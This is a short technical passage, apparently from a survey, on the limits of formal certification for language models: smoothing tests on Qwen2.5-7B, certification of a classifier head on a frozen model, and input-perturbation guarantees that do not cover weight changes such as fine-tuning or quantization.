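Two of the methods described here come close to covering language models. The smoothing test on Qwen2.5-7B gave a guaranteed radius too small to cover even a short fine-tuning run, and Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certify only the linear layer applied to a frozen model's output.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified the accuracy of a small text classifier. They call their results the first evidence that formal guarantees of preserved alignment are possible in systems built on language models. If a developer fine-tunes the language model itself, including the layers that generate text, the certificate doesn't guarantee anything about how the model will answer.

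Certification against altered inputs has been scaled to larger models than certification against altered weights. According to Murray, the most recent methods that multiply the input change by a constant work on models with billions of parameters. But these methods keep the weights fixed, so they don't cover quantization, memory faults or fine-tuning.
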